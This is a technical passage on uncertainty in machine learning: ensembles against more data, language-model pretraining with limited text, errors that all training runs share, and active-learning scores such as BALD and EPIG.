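Subtracting the seed noise that the grid did not average out reduces the CIFAR-10 ratio to 0.07 and the ImageNet ratio to 0.20.

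When the networks differ only slightly, the entropy measure behaves much like a variance, so the seed and sampling parts are equal when the number of networks is roughly one divided by the ratio of sampling to seed. Using the uncorrected figures, that is about nine networks for CIFAR-10, three each for ImageNet and AG News, and between one and two for the skin lesions. A team working on skin lesions would soon get more from new photographs than from training more networks, at least if the two cost the same. The taxi experiment by Jiménez and colleagues falls in the same range, with a sampling part about a third as large as the seed part.

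Jain and Bates concluded that engineers who want less uncertain predictions may do better to train a bigger ensemble than to collect more data.

### More data reduces other errors too

That advice compares how much an ensemble reduces the seed part with how much new data reduces the resampling part. But new data can also reduce the seed part and any shared error caused by having too few examples, so counting only the resampling part underestimates the benefit of more data.

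Jain and Bates's figures support this objection. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment on 5% and 25% of the images and got ratios of sampling uncertainty to training noise of 0.21 and 0.22, compared with 0.11 on the full set. If training noise had stayed constant while sampling uncertainty fell in proportion to 1/n, the ratio would have been 20 times as high with 2,500 images as with 50,000, but it was only about twice as high. Either sampling uncertainty fell much more slowly than 1/n or, more likely, training noise fell as well. Jain and Bates present the result as a sign that their conclusion does not depend on dataset size, and training noise was the larger of the two at all three sizes. But if both shrink together, the ratio is a poor guide to how much an engineer would gain from more images.

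Their experiment also does not show which remedy makes predictions more accurate. Controlled experiments in chemistry come closer to testing that. In *Characterizing Uncertainty in Machine Learning for Chemistry*, Heid, McGill and colleagues (2023) built an artificial dataset of 7.9 million molecules. They labeled each molecule with an enthalpy (roughly, its heat content), calculated by adding fixed contributions from small groups of atoms. The labels contained no noise and the network could in principle learn the rule exactly, so the team could introduce one kind of error at a time.

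In one experiment, researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 kcal/mol to the training labels and left the test labels clean. The network's error was higher than with clean training labels, but it kept falling as the training set grew. The effect of training-label noise on the predictions is part of sampling uncertainty, so more data can average it away. When the test labels were noisy too, the measured error was higher still, although the network was the same. An engineer who judges a model by noisy test labels may therefore see a lower limit on the measured error that neither more data nor more training can remove, even while the predictions are improving.

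Heid and colleagues found that ensembling corrects only the variance between networks that started from different initial weights. They point out that small datasets add to bias as well as variance, because the network has too little information to settle on a good solution. They use "bias" to mean whatever error remains after averaging over unlimited seeds on noise-free data, so it includes sampling uncertainty as well as shared error.

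The spread of an ensemble's predictions can be used to estimate the error that would remain with an unlimited number of networks. Adding seeds could remove at most the difference between the current error and this estimate. For data, the corresponding tool is a learning curve, which plots test error against training set size. Its slope helps forecast how much data a target accuracy would need. Unlike the variance formula, the learning curve includes all the error that more data can reduce, even error the networks share.

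Before paying for more data, an engineer can run two small checks. The first compares the error of one network with that of a few averaged networks, and the second compares networks trained on half the data with networks trained on all of it. Neither requires an estimate of σ² or τ². The second check measures the gain from the last doubling of the data, though, and the next doubling will usually help less.

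### Training language models on a fixed amount of text

Language models are a case where better training has replaced a lot of data. Developers first pretrain them to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) start from estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold each year while the supply of web text grows by 3%. They asked how good a model can get with a fixed 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute.

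The baseline was the usual approach of training larger models with more passes over the text. Both changes eventually made predictions on new text worse because the models overfitted, meaning they learned details of the training text that do not carry over. The lowest loss this approach reached was 3.75, where loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token.

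They then strengthened weight decay, a penalty that pulls a network's weights towards zero. The best setting for their largest models was more than 30 times the usual value. With this change, loss kept falling as the models grew from 150 million to 1.4 billion weights, and a curve fitted to the results approaches a loss of 3.43 as model size grows without limit.

Finally, they trained deep ensembles. The loss above the limiting value fell roughly in proportion to 1/m, as the τ²/m term does. One network with 300 million weights had a loss of 3.57, and the estimated limit for an ensemble of these networks was 3.34. An ensemble of three had a lower loss than the estimated limit for a single network of any size.

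| Training recipe | Best or limiting loss | Data the standard recipe would need |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe, tuned | 3.75 | 1× |
| Strong weight decay, one network of unlimited size | 3.43 | 2.29× |
| Unlimited ensemble of 300-million-weight networks | 3.34 | |
| Same ensemble, with settings chosen for ensembles | 3.27 | |
| Unlimited ensemble of networks of unlimited size | 3.17 | 5.17× |

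A drop in loss from 3.75 to 3.17 raises the geometric mean probability of the correct token from about 2.4% to 4.2%. The limits are extrapolated from a few model sizes and ensembles of up to five networks. Without extrapolation, the best single network did as well as the standard recipe trained on 2.09 times the data, and an ensemble of five did as well as the recipe trained on 3.75 times the data.

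The multiple of 5.17 combines the effects of weight decay and averaging seeds. Weight decay changes the training recipe, so it can reduce shared error and sampling uncertainty as well as training noise, while averaging seeds removes only training noise. Dividing 5.17 by 2.29, the multiple for weight decay alone, gives about 2.3 for the ensemble's own contribution. In this setting, averaging an unlimited number of networks helped slightly more than doubling the text.

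The best training settings for an ensemble differ from those for a single network. The ensemble did better when its members trained with about twice as many passes over the data and half the weight decay. Each member then overfits more, but much of the extra error differs between seeds, so averaging removes it. This change lowered the ensemble's limit from 3.34 to 3.27. Measuring τ² on networks tuned individually therefore understates what an ensemble could achieve.

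More text would also have helped, but slowly. Kim and colleagues repeated the work with up to 1.6 billion tokens and fitted curves in which the loss falls towards a floor of about 1.9 as the data grow. The exponents were 0.23 to 0.24, so each doubling of the text removes only about 15% of the gap to the floor, whereas under the 1/n rule a doubling would halve the sampling variance. The exponent and floor were nearly the same for the different recipes, so Kim and colleagues predict that the fivefold gain would persist with larger datasets, though they call this analysis preliminary.

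### Getting the benefit without running every network

An ensemble of eight networks needs eight times the compute for every prediction. Kim and colleagues reduced this cost by distillation, which trains one network, the student, to imitate a better model:

1. Train an ensemble on the real text.
2. Let the ensemble generate new text.
3. Train a fresh network on a mixture of the real and generated text.

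The ensemble of eight had a loss of 3.32, and a student with 300 million weights reached 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best ordinary network of that size. By the paper's calculation, the student kept 83% of the ensemble's gain. The budget formula can therefore leave most of the cost of running m networks out of k, but k still includes the cost of training them and the student.

Distillation even worked when the teacher was a single network of the same size as the student. The student then roughly matched 3.43, the limit for a single network of unlimited size. A possible explanation from earlier theoretical work is that such a student implicitly averages the teacher's solution and the one its own random start would lead to.

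Kim and colleagues also tested their approach by continuing to train Llama 3.2 3B, a pretrained Meta model with three billion weights, on 4 billion tokens from a 73-billion-token collection of mathematical text. With the collection's published training settings, the model's average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.3% to 30.6%. Smaller batches and repeated passes over the text raised it to 35.8%, and an ensemble of eight models reached 40.6%. A single model trained on all 73 billion tokens with the published settings scored 39.2%. Kim and colleagues describe this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency.

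Some of that gain comes from an uneven comparison, because the model trained on all 73 billion tokens did not use the better settings. Those settings alone added 5.2 points on the smaller dataset, slightly more than the 4.8 points from the ensemble. With them, the model trained on the full collection might have beaten the ensemble. The ensemble also had little left to gain from more networks, since going from four to eight added only 0.2 points.

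### When several short runs are worse than one long one

Ensembling is worthwhile only once each network has had enough training. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.8 billion weights on 100 million tokens and compared ways to divide a fixed number of passes over the text. With four passes in total, one network that made all four had a loss of 3.365. An ensemble of two networks with two passes each had a loss of 3.501, and an ensemble of four with one pass each had a loss of 3.687. The networks in the ensembles had learned too little for averaging to make up the difference.

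With a total of 256 passes, eight networks trained for 32 passes each reached a loss of 3.048, which was better than sixteen networks trained for 16 passes each. A single network stops improving long before 256 passes, so several networks become useful when the budget is large. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) puts the earlier limit for ordinary training at about four passes over the same text, after which fresh text is more useful. It also reports that strong regularisation and ensembling keep improving results well past the point where ordinary training overfits.

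Mandal and colleagues found that full, independent runs are an inefficient way to get different networks. Their method repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, within one run. They save a copy of the network at the end of each cycle, train each later copy partly to imitate the one before it, and weight the copies by how much each improves the combined predictions on text kept out of training. The method matched the loss of the 256-pass ensemble with about 56 passes, and reached 3.003 with all 256. The best number of independent starting points was one for budgets up to about 128 passes, two up to about 256 and three up to about 512, with little benefit from more.

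The budget formula does not account for this, because it assumes that each network takes a full training run and that its quality does not depend on how many other networks share the budget. In practice, the number of networks, m, should start at one and increase only when further training no longer improves the single network.

### The value of data depends on the model

The formula σ²/n + τ²/m also treats the gains from data and from training as separate, so the value of another example does not depend on the model. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar assumption in the scaling laws that developers use to plan pretraining. These laws usually add one term for model size and another for the amount of data, which implies the same penalty for having less text at every model size. Xu and colleagues trained five sizes of model on 100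 to 400 million tokens and found that the penalty grew with model size. An engineer planning a larger network should therefore expect more benefit from extra text than measurements on a small one would suggest.

They also found that training could replace some data if the model, in addition to its usual training, learned to predict the next token from copies of the text with random tokens hidden. Added to strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. It lowered the loss by only 0.006 for a model with 72 million weights, and by about 0.03 for the two largest models, the bigger of which had 1.4 billion.

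Generating new text from existing text falls somewhere between better training and more data. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) took 200 million tokens of web text and used another language model to write up to 32 rephrased versions of each document. Adding the rephrasings to the real text lowered the loss of a 300-million-weight network from 3.55 to 3.41, which they estimate would otherwise take 1.48 times as much real text. Joining each document's rephrasings into one long document raised this figure to 1.64, and inserting generated explanations between parts of the original document raised it to 1.80.

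The gains from rephrasing remained when Kim and colleagues averaged several networks, but the gains from distilling a network into another of its own size did not. This fits the idea that self-distillation mostly removes training noise, which the ensemble has already averaged away. Rephrasing must reduce some other part of the error. It may bring in information from outside the 200 million tokens, since Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which wrote the rephrasings, had trained on far more text. Kim and colleagues argue that this does not explain all of the gains, but they did not train a rephrasing model on the limited text alone, which they considered too expensive at a useful scale.

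## What if every training run makes the same error?

An error shared by every training run does not show up as disagreement between the networks, and averaging over more seeds does not remove it. Longer training, a larger model, weaker regularisation or more data may reduce it, depending on the cause.

### Why networks agree on a wrong answer

The simplest cause is a model that is too small. Suppose the true relationship is y = x² for inputs between 0 and 1, and the model can only draw straight lines. With plenty of data, every run ends at the line y = x − 1/6, because that line fits best. It is too high by 1/12 in the middle and too low by 1/6 at both ends. The runs agree exactly, so someone looking only at disagreement would conclude that the model had nothing left to learn. Neural networks can have a milder form of the same problem. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025),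 a study of networks that predict the outcomes of particle collisions, found that ensembling could not remove an error caused by the networks' limited flexibility.

Stopping training too early has a similar effect, because networks tend to learn the same things first. According to *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024), they begin by giving every input the same response, based on the overall statistics of the answers. Networks stopped at that point would all predict the city's average rent for every flat.

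The agreement lasts well beyond this first phase. In *Let's Agree to Agree*, Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019) trained 27 copies of ResNet-50, an image network, on ImageNet with different seeds. After a few passes through the data, every copy classified the same small share of images correctly and got most of the rest wrong, tending to choose the same wrong label. As training continued, the copies learned the remaining images in nearly the same order.

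Networks also learned images in almost the same order when Hacohen and colleagues trained them on separate parts of the training set. Errors of this kind therefore do not appear in sampling uncertainty or training noise. When the researchers compared different designs, the more powerful networks first learned the images that weaker ones could learn before learning others, so a larger model or more training would correct many of the shared mistakes.

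Strong regularisation also makes networks agree more closely. Suppose three networks predict that a flat's rent is €170, €200 and €230 above the city average, and the true figure is €200. If a stronger penalty pulls every prediction 40% of the way towards the average, they become €102, €120 and €138. The standard deviation across seeds falls from €30 to €18, but the average prediction is now €80 too low. Regularisation often still lowers the total error, as strong weight decay did in the pretraining experiments by Kim and colleagues. But a drop in disagreement after a change of penalty is not evidence of better predictions.

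### Shared error can look like noise

Many networks output a variance along with each prediction, as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. They learn it by minimising

(y − m)²/(2v) + log(v)/2

where y is the label, m the predicted mean and v the predicted variance. For a fixed m, the average loss at a given input is lowest when v equals the average squared distance between the labels and m. That distance has two parts:

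v = true noise variance + (true mean − m)²

If rents for a certain description vary with a standard deviation of €60 and the network's mean is €80 off, the network learns a standard deviation of €100. This figure combines the network's own error with the randomness in the rents, and the network can't separate the two.

Jiménez and colleagues showed this with the one-variable task described earlier, in which the true curve is the sine of 1/(5(x + 0.16)³). The curve goes through almost eight full cycles between 0 and 1, about six of them below 0.1. The standard deviation of the noise is x², so at x = 0.2 it is only 0.04, on a curve that swings between −1 and 1. A deep ensemble failed to follow the curve at small x, where it estimated substantial aleatoric noise although the labels had almost none, and its members barely disagreed. An engineer reading those two numbers would wrongly conclude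 that neither more data nor better training could help.

Averaged over the test inputs, the ensemble's predictions were 0.147 away from the true curve with 100 training examples and 0.100 with 500. The error in its noise estimate fell from 0.235 to 0.122. The networks with 500 examples also trained for twice as many passes, so the improvement could come from more data, more training or both. Jiménez and colleagues attribute the error on the left to regularisation. A shortage of examples may be just as important, because their sampling scheme puts only about 3% of the inputs below 0.1, which leaves about 15 of the 500 examples to trace six cycles.

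Researchers disagree somewhat about how much this matters for modern networks. *JUCAL* (2026) accepts that ensembles count the error of a too-restricted model as aleatoric noise, but argues that the problem vanishes once the model is flexible enough. Huang and colleagues took a similar view of very wide networks. Jiménez and colleagues' objection that finite data and regularisation still cause shared error applies to both. *Decomposing and Assessing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Wind Power Forecasting* (2026) takes a middle position, with a separate term for squared bias that disappears only as the amount of data goes to infinity and under suitable conditions.

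On the taxi data, the distortion was small on average. The ensemble estimated a noise variance of 0.1222, within 0.0004 of a benchmark from networks trained on a hundred times as many trips. The distortion was larger for the trips that the networks predicted worst. The benchmark is also an ensemble, though, so the comparison cannot reveal errors that both sets of networks share. Jiménez and colleagues recommend checking for bias separately, on held-out data or with expert knowledge, and treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds.

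### How much error can an ensemble recover?

Language models offer a way to measure shared error on a large scale, because their loss has a known lower limit in principle. Even a model that knew the true probability of every next token would have some loss, since text is not fully predictable. This is the irreducible loss, E. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues split everything above it into two parts:

average member's loss − E = (average member's loss − ensemble's loss) + (ensemble's loss − E)

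The equation is exact because it only adds and subtracts the ensemble's loss. The first bracket is the loss that ensembling removes, and it is zero if all the members agree. The second is the ensemble's remaining loss, which includes the errors that the members share.

For example, suppose only two tokens can come next and the first has a true probability of 90%. One network gives it 80% and another gives it 40%. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues mostly combine predictions by averaging the log probabilities and rescaling the resulting probabilities to add up to one, which here gives 62%. The average member has a loss of 0.619 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms), the ensemble 0.527 and a perfect model 0.325. Averaging removes 0.092 of the 0.294 nats between the average member and the perfect model, or 31%. The rest remains because both networks put the probability too low.

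With this way of averaging, the recovered loss is the same whichever token comes next, so it can be calculated without labels and used as a measure of disagreement. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) uses the equivalent result for the Brier score, where the gain from averaging equals the variance of the members' class probabilities.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues applied the split to 72 ensembles of public language models and to small models of their own that read text one byte at a time. They tested the public models on web text collected in August 2026, to reduce the chance that the models had trained on it. Both parts of the loss fell roughly as a power of model size, N. The recovered loss fell as N to the power −γ and the remaining loss as N to the power −α:

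| Model family | Parameters per model | γ (recovered loss) | α (remaining loss) | Recovered share projected at 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million to 405 million | 0.20 | 0.29 | 12–23% |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 76 million to 1.3 billion | 0.16 | 0.24 | 10–20% |
| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 191 million to 1.3 billion | 0.15 | 0.26 | 11–23% |
| Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 pairs | 0.5 billion to 15 billion | 0.12 | 0.28 | 17–42% |
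| Delphi | 447 million to 9.7 billion | 0.20 | 0.33 | 11–25% |
| Byte-level models | 0.9 million to 170 million | 0.08 | 0.17 | 11–14% |

In every family, the loss that remains after averaging falls faster with model size than the loss that averaging recovers, so the recovered share grows. With the Delphi exponents, a model ten times as large has 53% less remaining loss and 37% less recovered loss. If averaging recovered 10% of the smaller model's reducible loss, it would recover about 13% of the larger model's. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that disagreement falls slowly because it is concentrated on tokens that are hard to predict, where predictions improve slowly with size. They don't explain why the two parts follow power laws.

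In the measured cases, averaging over seeds still removes only a small share of the reducible loss. The largest Delphi models, with 9.7 billion parameters, had an average loss of 0.446 nats per byte. If the irreducible loss is 0.334, averaging an unlimited number of seeds would remove about 14% of the difference and leave 86%. The remaining loss includes errors from limited data, imperfect training and limited model size, so its size does not show which of these to fix.

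Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, had already found power laws in uncertainty estimates from ensembles and Bayesian methods, and concluded that epistemic uncertainty is not negligible even with very large datasets. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues argue that such laws describe only the part of the uncertainty that ensembles can detect.

Disagreement was still useful for comparing inputs. In the largest models of four public families, it explained 27% to 54% of the variation in how far predictions were from those of a larger reference model, compared with 10% to 27% for the entropy of a single model's prediction. Entropy did better for the byte-level models.

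In the byte-level models, disagreement changed little between 25 and 400 bytes of training text per parameter, although the loss kept falling. This steady disagreement fits the earlier evidence that training noise is nearly constant once the data are dense, but it does not show that more text would be wasted. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues could test this only on their own models, because the public models lack properly finished checkpoints for different amounts of text.

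### Ensembles against one larger model

Training an ensemble of two models takes about as much compute as training one model of twice the size on the same text. The ensemble is better if averaging lowers the loss more than doubling the size would. Most of the ensembles that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested did worse than the single larger model, though the gap generally narrowed as the models grew.

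Whether a pair of models beats a single model can depend on which single model it is compared with. Two 371-million-parameter models from the DataDecide family together had a loss of 0.5594, which beat the 0.5650 of a single 759-million-parameter model trained on the same text. But a 598-million-parameter model trained with the same compute on 24% more text matched the pair almost exactly. None of these models had reached the end of a training schedule designed for its budget, so these results are only a rough guide.

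As models grow, the loss recovered by ensembling shrinks more slowly than the gain from using a larger model, so the fitted laws imply that ensembles eventually do better. The predicted crossover is between 3 trillion and 1,600 trillion parameters per member for pairs in the Pythia family trained on fixed text, and between 20 billion and 750 billion for DataDecide models with equal compute. Ensembles already did better on specialised material such as chess games, folk tunes and formal proofs, where disagreement could be several times higher. Kim and colleagues also found large gains from ensembles, but they trained repeatedly on a small amount of text.

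### Ensembles that share part of their training

Training several large models from scratch is expensive, so developers look for cheaper ensembles. Late branching trains one model part of the way, then makes copies and continues each with the remaining text in a different order. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared the disagreement between such copies with that between fully independent runs. They found that

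share of disagreement lost ≈ 0.857 · (b/T)^0.445

where b is the amount of training before the branch and T is the total. For a pair of models, this gives:

| Training shared before the branch | Compute saved | Disagreement lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 31% |
| 50% | 25% | 63% |
| 90% | 45% | 82% |

Even a short shared phase causes a large loss by this measure. The copies inherit the mistakes that the parent made before the branch, so they agree on them and the ensemble shows little uncertainty there. The formula comes from one parent model per size, with branch points between 0.5% and 62.5% of training, so the last row is an extrapolation. The formula also gives a loss of 86% for copies that share all their training, when the loss should be 100% because those copies are identical.

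Light fine-tuning reduces disagreement further. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a trained model's weights and trains only small added matrices, so producing many variants takes little compute. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues froze byte-level models after 62.5% of training and finished with LoRA, pairs of variants disagreed only 9% to 18% as much as pairs of independent models. Larger added matrices lowered each variant's loss but did not consistently restore the disagreement. The averaged variants also had a higher loss than one model trained normally throughout. The LoRA runs used a different optimiser set-up, so the low rank may not account for the whole difference.

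Adding disagreement artificially does not help much either. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues rewarded a branched copy for differing from its parent, disagreement rose to 2.3–2.7 times its previous level. But the members' own losses rose by 93–106% of the extra amount recovered, which cancelled most or all of the benefit.

Training ensemble members independently from different seeds improves uncertainty estimates but does not remove the errors they share. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) examined a robotic world model, a network that predicts how a robot's state will change. The model's ensemble members share most of their layers, and replacing them with independently trained networks made the uncertainty estimates about twice as good. The independent ensemble was still overconfident by a factor of 5.2 when predicting a hundred steps ahead. Its one-standard-deviation intervals contained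 the true outcome 15% of the time, compared with 68% for calibrated intervals.

### How the results depend on the irreducible loss

Nobody knows the irreducible loss of web text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated it at 0.317 nats per byte, with a plausible range of 0.260 to 0.334, by choosing the value that best fitted their power laws across five model families. The upper end is the lowest loss any model they tested reached on the same text.

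The recovered loss and the late-branching results only compare models with each other, so they do not depend on the estimate of the irreducible loss, but the remaining loss does. For the largest Delphi models, the recovered share is 14% if the irreducible loss is 0.334 and 9% if it is 0.260. The projections to a trillion parameters and the predicted crossover points are given as ranges for the same reason.

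The conclusion that the share grows with size holds across the whole range. It would reverse for the public families only if the irreducible loss were below about 0.14 to 0.20, depending on the family. But the range assumes that the power laws are correct. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that a single power law for the total reducible loss fitted about as well as separate laws for its two parts. Combined with the law for recovered loss, the single law would eventually make the recovered share exceed 100%. That is impossible, so at least one of these two laws must change at some larger size.

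### A diagnostic procedure

Most projects have no estimate of the irreducible loss, but an engineer can still find out whether more training or more data helps by trying each on a small scale. It makes sense to try more training first, because disagreement between the networks means little until each one has trained properly.

1. Compare the training loss with the held-out loss. If both are high and close together, the network has not fitted even the examples it has, and shared error is the likely problem. "High" needs a reference point, such as a stronger model's loss or the spread among repeated labels. If the training loss is much lower than the held-out loss, the network is overfitting, so averaging seeds, more data or stronger regularisation should help. The comparison says little when a model reads each text only once, as in much pretraining, because the loss on each new batch is then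 already a held-out loss.

2. Train for longer, for example with twice as many passes. If the held-out loss falls, the network was undertrained, and it is worth repeating the step until the gain stops. If the training loss falls while the held-out loss rises, the network is overfitting. Each run needs its own complete learning-rate schedule, since a checkpoint from the middle of a long run usually performs worse than a finished run of that length.

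3. Try a larger model on the same data, and separately a weaker penalty. A lower held-out loss means that the smaller model or the stronger penalty was causing shared error. A larger model that does worse may only need a different penalty, as Kim and colleagues found with weight decay. If the training loss stays high whatever the size, the labels may be noisy or the inputs may lack information that the answer depends on.

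4. Train a second seed and average the two networks. A pair recovers about half of what an unlimited ensemble would, so twice the gain is an estimate of the most that extra seeds can offer. If that is less than steps 2 or 3 gained for the same compute, the money is better spent there.

5. Compare training on half of the data with training on all of it, as described earlier. If the loss is still falling, more data of the same kind should help, even if the seeds agree closely. A large gain from data combined with a small gain from seeds suggests sampling uncertainty, or a shared error due to having too few examples.

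If none of these steps lowers the held-out loss, the remaining error may be aleatoric, but it may also come from something this kind of data cannot reveal, like the hidden bit in the example from Young. In a noisier version of that example, the label has either a 10% or a 90% chance of being 1, depending on the bit. The best prediction without the bit is 50%, and eight small networks all learned to predict that. As training increased 3,000-fold, their disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 nats, but knowing the bit would still have removed 0.368 nats of uncertainty, the same amount as at the start. None of the five steps would have lowered the loss of the trained networks.

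## Which data are worth collecting?

When more data would help but labels are expensive, an engineer can try to pick the examples that will help most. In active learning, the current model guides that choice. The usual procedure starts with a small labelled set and a large pool of unlabelled inputs:

1. Train the model on the labelled set.
2. Give every input in the pool a score that estimates how useful its label would be.
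3. Obtain labels for the inputs with the highest scores, from people or from experiments.
4. Add the new examples to the labelled set and repeat until the budget runs out.

The alternative is to label a random sample of the pool, which takes no planning and gives a training set that resembles the pool.

### How much one label would reveal

A simple score for choosing inputs to label is the entropy of the model's prediction, which is highest where a classifier is least sure. But entropy is also high when the label is as random as a coin flip, and collecting that label teaches the model nothing. Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD) is meant to avoid such inputs. It scores each input by how much its label is expected to reduce uncertainty about the network's weights.

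Let θ stand for the weights, and treat the members of an ensemble as equally plausible values of θ. For an input with unknown label y, the score is

BALD = H(θ) − H(θ | y)

Here H(θ) is the entropy of the weights now, and H(θ | y) is the entropy that would remain, on average, after seeing the label. This looks impossible to compute for a network with millions of weights, but there are two ways to write the joint entropy of θ and y:

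H(y) + H(θ | y) = H(θ) + H(y | θ)

Rearranging gives

BALD = H(y) − H(y | θ)

The first term is the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction, and the second is the average entropy of the members' own predictions. Their difference is the quantity that Jain and Bates split into a seed part and a resampling part, and computing it requires no retraining.

Suppose ten networks give each of two photographs an average probability of 0.5 of showing a cat. For the first photograph, every network gives 0.5. The average prediction and each network's prediction all have an entropy of 1 bit, so the score is 0. For the second, five networks give 0.1 and five give 0.9. The average prediction still has an entropy of 1 bit, but each network's prediction has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, so the score is 0.53 bits.

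The original definition gives the same answer for the second photograph. Before the label arrives, the two groups of networks are equally plausible, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty. If the label is "cat", the second group becomes nine times as plausible as the first, and 0.47 bits remain. If it is "not a cat", the first group becomes nine times as plausible as the second, and 0.47 bits again remain.

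A batch can provide less information than the sum of its inputs' scores. If the pool contains two near-copies of the second photograph, their scores add up to 1.06 bits, but their labels together provide only 0.74 because the second label partly repeats the first. A team that labels the thousand highest-scoring inputs may therefore collect the same information many times. A variant called BatchBALD scores the whole batch together.

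The BALD score is also reliable only if the ensemble disagrees where a label would be informative. The eight networks in Young's experiment agreed almost completely, so their score would be close to zero, although a label would have provided 0.53 bits of information. A deep ensemble's score can instead be too high if its members still disagree where data are already dense.

### Information the predictions need

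Labels can provide a lot of information about a model's weights without improving its predictions on the inputs that matter. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, illustrate this with a Gaussian process, a model in which nearby inputs have similar outputs. The task is to predict outputs for inputs between 0 and 1, but the learner labels the inputs 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100. With their settings, each label gives about half a bit of information about the unknown function, so the ten labels together have a BALD score of about 5 bits. These labels give almost no information about the outputs for inputs between 0 and 1, because the nearest label is nine units away and the model's outputs are almost uncorrelated at that distance. Bickford Smith and colleagues proved that, as the number and spacing of the labels grow, the BALD score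 goes to infinity while the useful information goes to zero.

Large pools make this worse because they contain more unusual inputs. In 100 runs of a two-variable classification task, each with a budget of 50 labels, BALD kept selecting points at the extremes, and its accuracy fell as the pool grew. With 100,000 unlabelled inputs, it did far worse than random selection.

Their alternative is the expected predictive information gain (EPIG). It needs a sample of target inputs x\*, meaning inputs like those the model will have to predict. For each candidate x, it measures how much the candidate's label would be expected to reduce uncertainty about a target's label y\*:

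EPIG(x) = average over x\* and y of [H(y\* | x\*) − H(y\* | x\*, x, y)]

Suppose a letting agency has four equally plausible networks that predict whether a home will be let within a week. The agency can pay to learn the outcome for either a houseboat or an ordinary flat, and it needs predictions for other ordinary flats.

| | Houseboat | Flat A (could label) | Flat B (needs a prediction) |
|---|---|---|---|
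| Network 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Network 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Network 3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Network 4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| BALD score, bits | 0.53 | 0.28 | |
| EPIG score for flat B, bits | 0 | 0.10 | |

BALD selects the houseboat. But a "yes" for the houseboat only makes networks 3 and 4 more plausible than 1 and 2, and the networks within each pair still disagree about flat B, so its prediction stays at 0.5. A "yes" for flat A makes networks 2 and 4 more plausible, which raises the prediction for flat B to 0.68.

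EPIG takes more computation, because it compares every candidate with many target inputs, but it needs no retraining. Bickford Smith and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits with 300 labels and 20 seeds. It beat BALD and random selection in all three versions of the task. Its lead over BALD was widest when the task was to tell 1s from 7s but the pool contained all ten digits. EPIG still did well when they drew the target inputs from the pool. On three smaller datasets, it did anywhere from clearly better than BALD to about the same.

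### Does one label change the next prediction?

The test in the flat example can also be used to judge uncertainty estimates in general. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) describes a drawing that a network classifies as a rabbit or a duck with equal probability. Either people disagree about the drawing, or the network has seen too few examples to predict what they would call it. The single probability is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires predicting two people's labels together.

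| Labels from two people | People disagree | Network lacks data |
|---|---|---|
| Rabbit, rabbit | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Rabbit, duck | 0.25 | 0 |
| Duck, rabbit | 0.25 | 0 |
| Duck, duck | 0.25 | 0.5 |

If people disagree, hearing "rabbit" from the first person leaves the probability that the second says "rabbit" at 50%. If the network lacks data, the first answer determines the second. Something similar happens with the two cat photographs. An ensemble makes a joint prediction by multiplying each member's probabilities for the two labels and averaging the products. When all members give "cat" a probability of 0.5, learning that the first label is "cat" leaves the probability that the second is also "cat" at 0.5. When half the members give 0.1 and half give 0.9, it rises to 0.82.

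Osband and colleagues score joint predictions with the joint log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to all the labels together. Suppose everyone calls the drawing a rabbit. Both columns give each single label a probability of 0.5, so their ordinary loss is the same, 0.69 nats. But for the pair of labels, the loss is 1.39 nats for the first column and 0.69 for the second. Because this test uses real labels, it also penalises an ensemble whose members disagree for no good reason, which a measure of disagreement alone would not do.

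Osband and colleagues proved that a model with a low ordinary loss can still lead to decisions no better than guessing, while a low joint loss leads to nearly optimal decisions. Comparing models by joint loss is harder when inputs have many variables, because it may take a very large set of randomly drawn inputs to tell good models from bad ones, so they used a special sampling scheme. On ImageNet, adding a small extra network to a trained classifier hardly changed its ordinary loss but brought its joint loss below that of an ensemble of 100 networks.

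### Predicting the error directly

Scores based on disagreement miss any error that all the networks share. *DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by training a second model to predict the first model's error on new inputs. Subtracting an estimate of the aleatoric noise leaves the part of the error that a better model could remove.

In the earlier example of a network whose rent predictions are €80 off, the average squared error is 10,000. Subtracting the noise variance of 3,600 leaves 6,400, the square of €80. This works even if every network in an ensemble makes the same mistake. The noise variance has to be estimated separately, for example from several rents for the same description. When no such estimate is available, Lahlou and colleagues use the whole predicted error as a cautious upper estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

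In active learning, the first model's error at an input usually shrinks once it trains on that input. A second model trained only on the old error would keep selecting the same input. Lahlou and colleagues therefore record the error on each new label before retraining, along with facts about the data at that moment, such as the density of training examples near the input. The second model can then learn that errors are smaller where there are more data.

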